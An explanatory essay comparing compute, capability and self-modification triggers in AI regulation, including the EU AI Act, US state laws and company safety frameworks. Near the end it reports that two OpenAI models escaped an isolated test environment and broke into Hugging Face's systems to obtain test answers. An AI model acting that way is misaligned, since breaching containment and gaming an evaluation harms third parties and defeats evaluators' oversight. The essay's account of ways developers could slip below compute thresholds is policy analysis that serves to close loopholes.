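# Self-modification as a regulatory trigger for advanced AI, compared with compute and capability thresholds

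## What a regulatory trigger has to do

A regulatory trigger is a condition that a company or product must meet before a rule imposes duties, limits or a halt on it. Legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence need one because they usually mean to burden only the few developers whose systems could do severe harm. There are three main candidates. A compute trigger fires when a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) to train a model. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 and California at 10^26. A capability trigger fires when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A self-modification trigger fires when an AI system can change its own workings, does change them, or builds its successor.

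Compute triggers are already in statutes, while capability triggers are mostly in companies' own safety policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of these frameworks also address the automation of AI research, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), so the idea behind the self-modification trigger is familiar to the industry. In October 2025 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked when self-improvement crosses a line that needs regulatory attention, a question that such a trigger would have to answer. Some of his colleagues in Congress want measurement first. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the US standards agency NIST would track self-improvement as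 it develops, but someone would still have to decide when it needs regulatory attention.

### From "the most advanced" to a measurable test

Two bills introduced by Rep. Nathaniel Moran show how hard it is to define which models a law covers. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, developers of "the most advanced" models would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about safety incidents, breaches of security and any dangerous capabilities they find, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced with Rep. Ted Lieu, would require developers of "the most powerful" systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to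 Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). These phrases are adequate for an announcement, but a company's lawyer has to determine whether the law covers a model due out next month.

Two sensible definitions of "frontier AI" are of limited help as regulatory triggers because both make a model's status depend on other developers' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it trails the best systems by at most a year across a wide range of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer would need its rivals' scores and an agreed set of benchmarks, and its model could stop meeting the definition because a competitor had released something better. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending.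 A company can find all of these in its own records.

The European Union's AI Act combines a relative capability standard with a fixed compute threshold. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains, the Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To identify these models, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than a given amount of compute has such capabilities.

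*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to those who exceed it. The report uses "threshold" for the whole rule. It is clearer to use "threshold" only for the value and call the whole rule a "trigger", because two triggers with the same threshold can behave very differently.

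The main argument for a regulatory trigger is certainty. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute as a measure but accept the need for bright lines, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers uncertain and discourage innovation. A trigger also lets legislators act before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while rules that wait for proof may come after the damage. An if-then rule partly avoids this dilemma because its duties don't apply until its condition is met, but it works only if someone can tell when that has happened.

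### What there is to measure

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for any input. In training, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

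Fine-tuning trains a model further on narrower data, such as a collection of radiological images, and changes its weights again. Inference is the use of a trained model, as when a person asks for a travel plan and the model produces one from what it learned earlier. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during inference, but the quality of the answer can still vary, because models tend to do better on hard problems when they use more computation on intermediate steps.

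Scaffolding is the software around a model that supplies it with memory, a web browser, other tools and a loop for planning and acting. It turns a model that only produces text into an agent that carries out tasks. Engineers therefore distinguish a model from a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

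An AI system can gain abilities without a new training run if its owner gives it better tools or lets it compute for longer. A regulator who measures the weights on one day may therefore learn little about what the system can do six months later. A rule about self-modification has to specify which of the weights, scaffolding and hardware count as the "self".

### The five parts of a trigger

Any workable trigger has five parts.

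1. **The quantity.** What does the rule measure, and is it a property of a model, a system or a company? Bommasani and colleagues sort the usual choices into properties of the developer (headcount), of the cost (training compute), of the model (a benchmark score) and of the impact (number of users).
2. **The measurer and the method.** The developer, an auditor, a regulator or a provider of cloud computing might take the measurement, and two of them may get different answers unless the rule fixes a procedure.
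3. **The cutoff.** This is the threshold proper, the value at which the trigger fires.
4. **The moment.** A developer can take the measurement before training, after training, before using the system inside the company, or before releasing it to the public.
5. **The consequence.** Crossing the line might oblige a developer to file a notice, run tests, add safeguards or stop.

Heim and Koessler advise drafters to start from the risk, then ask which models could pose it, which metric identifies those models, what value of it to use as the cutoff, and which requirements to attach. They treat these questions as interdependent, so changing a requirement may call for a different cutoff or a different metric.

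The easiest part of a trigger to overlook is when it takes effect. A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover a system that a company keeps for its own research, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about such internal systems. This gap is serious for self-modification because a system may help build its successor for months before any customer sees either of them.

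American banking law shows how the five parts work and how they fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter safety standards on large bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. The quantity was total consolidated assets, which each company reports from its own accounts under supervision. Congress later raised the cutoff from $50 billion to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards from $100 billion upward (Federal Register, 2026). The consequence was graded, with the Federal Reserve sorting large banks into four categories of standards.

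In 2023 three large banks failed. Silicon Valley Bank was below the $250 billion line. It was already subject to the regime for large banks, but it had grown so fast that most of the requirements had not yet phased in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The other two escaped the regime because neither was a bank holding company. The cutoff, the timing and the choice of what to measure therefore each left gaps in coverage. It is less clear how much these gaps mattered. The official review reported by Fortune (2023) concluded that tougher requirements might not have prevented Silicon Valley Bank's failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

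### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can miss a dangerous system, which either stays below the threshold or crosses it too late for the resulting duties to help. It can also give a false alarm by catching a harmless system. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that rules based on compute will always do both. The same problem affects other measures because, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, most risks vary continuously while a threshold cuts at one place. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, a regulator needs to measure something that tracks the danger more closely.

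The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the rule requires once triggered. If catching a dangerous system averts a loss L and each false alarm costs C, the trigger does more good than harm as long as it catches fewer than L/C harmless systems for every dangerous one. As a hypothetical example, if a report costs a developer 1 unit and a timely report on a dangerous system averts a loss of 50, there must be fewer than 50 false alarms per dangerous system caught. If the rule requires a halt that costs 500 and averts a loss of 1,000, there must be fewer than two.

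Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Crude proxies should trigger only light, provisional duties, better proxies can trigger burdensome, definitive ones, and, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher cutoffs. The arithmetic shows that this last point assumes the burden of a requirement grows faster than the harm it prevents. Otherwise, there is no reason to accept fewer false alarms for a halt than for paperwork. Someone who believes that a halt would prevent a catastrophe worth a million units should accept two thousand mistaken halts for each correct one. Much of the disagreement over where to set a halting trigger is therefore about L, the harm a halt would prevent, and refining the measurement will not settle it.

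Whatever the value of L, paperwork produces information for the next decision. This is the reason for using a trigger that is easy to apply as a filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a compute threshold as a prompt for further scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using compute to identify models of potential concern, and risk and capability thresholds to decide on extra safety measures. However, a system that the filter misses never reaches the more detailed test.

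Legislators can also include ways to correct a trigger's mistakes. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can correct a false alarm by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. To correct a miss, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model. The second remedy is less dependable because a company the rule has missed, unlike one caught by mistake, has no reason to come forward.

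### Six tests of a trigger

Heim and Koessler list the features that make a metric useful to regulators, and Bommasani and colleagues give a shorter list. With some regrouping, the two lists yield six tests that apply to compute, capability and self-modification.

One test of a trigger is how well it tracks risk. Nobody can measure the danger directly, so every candidate is a proxy. Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would leave out part of the danger, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can absorb an attack.

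Outsiders should be able to measure a regulatory trigger. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which a company published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether it was exempt or ignoring the law. Compute is easier to verify because the owner of a data centre can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking whether an AI system wrote the code for its successor would require far deeper access.

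How early a trigger fires limits what the rule can require. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they learn test scores only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. It makes little sense to impose standards for handling training data on a developer who discovers after deployment that the rule applies. An activity trigger, which depends on what a developer or system is doing rather than on what the system could do, cannot fire before the activity begins unless the rule also requires developers to declare their plans.

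A regulatory trigger should be hard to game, meaning that a developer can't lower the measured quantity without also lowering the danger. Heim and Koessler argue that with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, while a developer who adjusts a score on one benchmark may keep nearly all of the model's ability. Gaming can also make models less reliable, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn imagine developers who stop training just below the threshold and release more error-prone models as a result.

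A trigger creates work for developers, who must comply, and for regulators, who must check that they have. A trigger based on a quantity that rises with a developer's budget, such as training compute, spares small firms and university laboratories. This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper and smaller organisations cross the same threshold.

Someone needs the authority to update a regulatory trigger, and for a compute threshold that means being able to move the cutoff in either direction, since the right direction is not always obvious. Heim and Koessler give a reason to lower the threshold over time, which is that better algorithms get more ability from the same computation. They also give a reason to raise it, which is that experience may show that the models it catches are harmless. Bommasani and colleagues also want a mechanism for replacing the metric itself, in case it stops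 having much to do with the danger.

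## Training compute: how it is counted and where it fails

One multiplication gives a good estimate of a model's training compute. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, each of the model's parameters (nearly all of them weights) takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. This gives the usual rule:

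FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the threshold in American state laws.

Many newer models are sparse, meaning that each token uses only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Idle parameters do no arithmetic, so only the active ones belong in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Meta's model, but DeepSeek reported that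 it scored higher on most benchmarks.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, allow this kind of estimate and also one based on the hardware. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips carry out about 4 × 10^25 operations. The 40% is the uncertain part of this estimate, but an error of a few percentage points matters only when the total is close to a threshold.

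### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Compute threshold | Does the developer's own fine-tuning count? | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
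| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Computing worth more than $100 million | Not stated | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Before the House |

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under recital 111 of the Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later changes by the original provider, even after release, count as part of the same model. The provider therefore can't restart the count by renaming a fine-tuned version.

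Companies that modify someone else's model face a looser limit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the Meta model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is more than the Act's threshold for a new model, without becoming a provider. But the guidelines are not binding and the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually, so a company that tried this could not be sure of the outcome.

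The three state laws share most of their wording. The California text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the New York text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) both count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Both also cover a developer who has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so duties can start before the run is over. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's text before final passage, counts compute the same way, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law kept the threshold and the rule on modifications. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier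 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under these laws, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a model and report serious safety incidents. Only developers whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed had a model test that combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A developer counted as large once it had spent $100 million on computing for such models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records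 that the governor signed it on 27 March 2026. Under the earlier test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would have become a large developer as soon as it trained a big enough model. Now it has only the lighter duties, however much compute it uses, as does a laboratory that keeps its systems for its own research and sells nothing.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), measures compute in dollars. It covers a system "developed" with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the going U.S. cloud price, which the Secretary of Homeland Security determines. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations on the chips described above. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A dollar threshold therefore rises, in operations,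 as computing gets cheaper. It continues to target big spenders and spare small firms, but it is even worse than a fixed operation count at catching a dangerous model trained cheaply.

H.R. 9917 uses the word "developed", which is also looser than "trained". It could include failed runs and experiments, and the bill doesn't mention fine-tuning. The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to third parties and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The bill gained a cosponsor as recently as October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026).

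### The case for compute

The European Commission chose compute because it could not draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a company can calculate fairly easily. The Commission's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions above and below that threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

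Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a compute limit can take effect before a dangerous ability exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to stop large training runs, and they see this early timing as the main advantage of compute limits. They add that tests of a model can miss dangers no one thought to test for.

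Large training runs are also hard to hide, since they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network traffic to bill their customers. Researchers have used such signals to tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. Billing records also don't cover a company's own data centres. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report, and have no independent way to verify them.

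The state threshold also applies to very few companies for now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that training compute is still strongly linked to danger. The models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable, the most widely used and the most likely to show abilities that their developers did not expect. They would still use compute only as a first filter, followed by capability tests.

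### Where compute misses dangerous models

Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold the most. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. The compute required would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months at a threefold yearly gain and in under seven months at a sixtyfold gain.

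Barnett thinks compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that managed 4 × 10^13 operations per second would complete about 1.3 × 10^21 in a year. If training such a model takes 10^26 operations today, training methods would have to improve for about ten years at the low estimate of progress, or less than three at the high one, before the card could train it in a year. This range is too wide to predict with much confidence how long a given threshold will last.

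Some of the gains come from new designs. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard designs after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the formula above, training a model of the same size on a sixth as many tokens takes a sixth of the compute.

How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. Leading developers have put their efficiency gains into still larger training runs. In the hardware paper, Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of frontier systems, so a rule meant to monitor the leaders will keep covering them. A rule meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon faces a bigger problem, because that ability remains dangerous even when it takes less compute to achieve (although better defences might help). In a finding in SB 53, California's legislature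 concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may need a new law.

As training compute grows, a fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would exempt these models.

Distillation is a more direct way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Suppose a teacher that uses 400 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total, including the compute used to generate the synthetic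 data, is just under 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. To cover the student, a rule would have to count the teacher's training compute or explicitly mention distillation.

New York's legislature did name distillation in the original RAISE Act. According to JD Supra, the act covered distilled models at a compute cost of $5 million, a twentieth of the figure for other models. The 2026 amendment dropped that clause. Weil and colleagues sensibly suggest that a distilled copy hardly needs a second set of paperwork, but that a rule meant to prevent a particular harm may not work unless it covers copies.

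Reinforcement learning after pre-training also creates problems for compute thresholds. At this stage the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If a model with 37 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, this takes about eight operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That adds only 9% to the pre-training total calculated earlier. The state laws count this compute, but they give every operation the same weight, and an operation used to practise hard problems may add more dangerous ability than one used to read web pages. Reinforcement learning also weakens the advance notice that makes compute thresholds attractive, because a developer may decide on another round months after pre-training ends and cross the threshold then.

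No statute in the table counts inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers this omission the clearest loophole, and suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each answer. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement. Weil and colleagues reply that, for any given amount of inference compute, the model with more training still tends to perform better.

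These two positions are compatible, and the practical question is who can afford the inference. Training is a one-time expense, but extra inference adds to the cost of every answer. Extra inference is therefore a poor way to serve millions of customers cheaply, but a much better way to solve a few very valuable problems, which might include designing a weapon or finding a better way to train AI models. Barnett is somewhat reassuring on this point, because dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters that regulators already watch.

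Distributed training, where a developer spreads one run over several sites, doesn't change the total compute an honest developer would report, but it makes that total harder for outsiders to check. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second. Five clusters at half that speed would each have stayed below the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could together carry out 10^26 operations in about twelve days if software could spread the work across them efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, and having internet providers help spot the traffic. Each measure would make the regime more intrusive, and a capable adversary might still hide the traffic from internet providers.

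### Gaming the count

A developer might try to stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run. It could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then spend another 6 × 10^25 on further training from the same weights and call the result a new model. This doesn't work under the rules as written. The state laws add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the EU treats the provider's later work as part of the same model. Ansari lists other known ways to stay below a threshold, including reusing components of existing models and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. The cumulative count should cover these too if the work counts as a material modification of an earlier foundation model.

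Splitting the work between companies is harder to deal with. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a sister company that adds another 7 × 10^25, the total of 1.4 × 10^26 is over California's threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute on the model, and neither company has. The law's revenue test includes affiliates, but its compute test doesn't mention them. A court might well disregard the arrangement. The New York and Illinois texts leave less doubt, because both define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

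The EU's one-third allowance could be exploited in a similar way. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute to the same model, one after another, and nearly double its training compute without any of them exceeding the allowance. Orrick notes that work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, so a provider couldn't avoid the threshold by hiring the three companies, but this wouldn't cover companies acting independently.

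The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. On a literal reading, a developer that moved part of a training run to integer arithmetic would lower its total under the AI Act without doing less computation. A developer that can choose between estimating compute from the architecture and from the hardware also has a reason to prefer the smaller estimate. These small manipulations matter only to developers near the threshold, since, as Weil and colleagues observe, most will be far above or below it.

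### Keeping the threshold current

Cumulative counting prevents much of the gaming but doesn't address efficiency gains, which require updating the threshold. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, provided for no updates beyond an adjustment for inflation. They recommend reviews on a fixed timetable, an agency with the expertise to carry them out, and a purpose clause that limits how far the agency may extend the law.

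The present rules differ in who can update their thresholds and definitions. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually thereafter, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's new AI office will start recommending updates in 2028, and the Illinois text sets 2029 for the same task.

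If a recommendation takes a year to prepare and another year to become law, and training efficiency triples each year, the old threshold will be nine times too high by the time the new one applies.

California's review may lead to a higher compute threshold. Under SB 53, the department is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier", which use more compute each year. A higher threshold would suit a law about industry leaders, but dangerous models trained with less compute could more easily fall below it. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, and compute does well on all three criteria.

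Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a way to decide how far to lower the threshold. A regulator would run a broad set of capability tests on new models and lower the threshold whenever one reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. The researchers reject such tests as the main trigger but think them good enough for recalibrating a threshold, with a generous safety margin. A lower threshold would apply to more than a few firms, however. The Meta model would be well above a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 and the DeepSeek model just below it, and anyone can download both.

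### When AI systems make training cheaper

The efficiency figures so far describe progress made largely by human researchers. If AI systems find better training methods, each generation reduces the compute that its successors need. Suppose automated research raised the yearly gain from threefold to tenfold. An ability that requires 10^26 FLOP would then require only 10^25 after one year instead of about two, and the threshold would be ten times too high at every annual review. Self-improvement could therefore make a compute trigger ineffective even if no developer tried to evade it.

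Training-compute thresholds would capture little of the research itself, which would consist mostly of inference, as AI agents read results, write code and propose experiments, and many small training runs. A laboratory could use more than 10^26 operations on this work in a year without any of it counting towards the training compute of any one model under the state laws. The word "developed" in the Kill Switch Act might cover some of it. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI progress back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as training runs, and that restrictions aimed at human researchers would work far less well once AI systems could do the research.

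Experiments need chips, so the companies with the most chips are likely to be the ones whose systems improve fastest. A regulator could still identify these companies by counting all the compute each one uses, even when no single model exceeds a compute threshold. A proposed California bill moves towards this by capping the compute a developer uses for self-improvement, though enforcing the cap would require checking what the developer's chips are doing as well as how many it has.

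## Dangerous-capability scores: how a test result becomes a trigger

A compute threshold depends on how much computing goes into a model, while a capability trigger depends on what the finished model can do. Developers measure this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. These tests are much closer than compute to what legislators worry about. A good test can reveal a dangerous ability even in a distilled model that stays far below every compute threshold. But a test produces only a score, and people have to make many choices before a score can trigger a duty.

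### From a threat model to a judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, a description of who could use an AI system to cause which harm, and how. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

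OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model and defines it in words, not numbers. In biology, a model reaches the lower of two levels, called High, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to make a weapon, so OpenAI needs a theory about what holds novices back. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, the theory is that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, including working out why an experiment has failed. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments.

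Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level described in words. For a set of 322 virology questions, OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, a score that about one in five expert virologists can beat.

The testers next try to bring out the most the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score however much it knows, and a model without tools fails tasks that it could do with them. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker may find ways around refusals. If the company plans to publish a model's weights, the testers should also fine-tune it, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can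 do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

Astra took four biology tests for the High level:

| What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
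| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

On the test of practical knowledge, Astra scores well below or well above the threshold, depending on how the testers treat refusals. OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which put Astra above the threshold on three of four tests, and treated the model as High as a precaution.

OpenAI's trigger is a judgement that uses the scores as evidence, and no formula turns three out of four into "High". Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

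A legislator who wanted a firmer rule could write the 80% into law, but some models would then fall above or below it by chance, because the test of practical knowledge has only 60 questions. A model that could answer exactly 80% of all such questions would score between about 70% and 90% on a random set of 60 in 95% of cases.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

A low score can rule a capability out if the testers have tried hard enough to elicit it. A model that can't spot simple laboratory mistakes, even with good tools and no refusals, probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. But a high score on the same test doesn't show that a model can, because answering questions is much easier than getting a beginner through months of laboratory work. To show that, testers need something closer to the real task, such as a trial in which people do harmless laboratory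 work with and without the model's help. A model may pass the easier test long before anyone can show that it would succeed at the real task.

Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had tied stricter safeguards to capability levels set in advance, and it found these levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

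Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that its own uncertainty made the case for action weak.

When test results are inconclusive, a company can choose to be cautious, but a law has to specify whether the trigger applies. A trigger that requires proof of the capability misses every model with inconclusive results, while one that applies unless the developer can rule the capability out covers them all. The two versions could therefore cover very different numbers of models even with the same tests and scores. Requiring developers to rule the capability out will produce many false alarms, which is tolerable if the trigger leads to further testing. If it leads to a halt, the false alarms are justified only if the harm averted is very large.

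### OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI applied both standards to one model within a month. The higher of its two levels is called Critical, and in cybersecurity a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
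- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test they were taking. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several specialists thought the models had already reached Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that a plain reading of the threshold supported this, but that the words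 "all severity levels" left room for dispute because the flaws the models had used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident but did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold.

A real break-in is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, but it didn't settle the matter. More testing wouldn't have either, because people disagreed about what the text required. A regulator enforcing the same text would have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

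The August announcement concerned a different model, Astra, which was still in development and had played no part in the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

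OpenAI then looked for evidence that the capability was present. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was suspect because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

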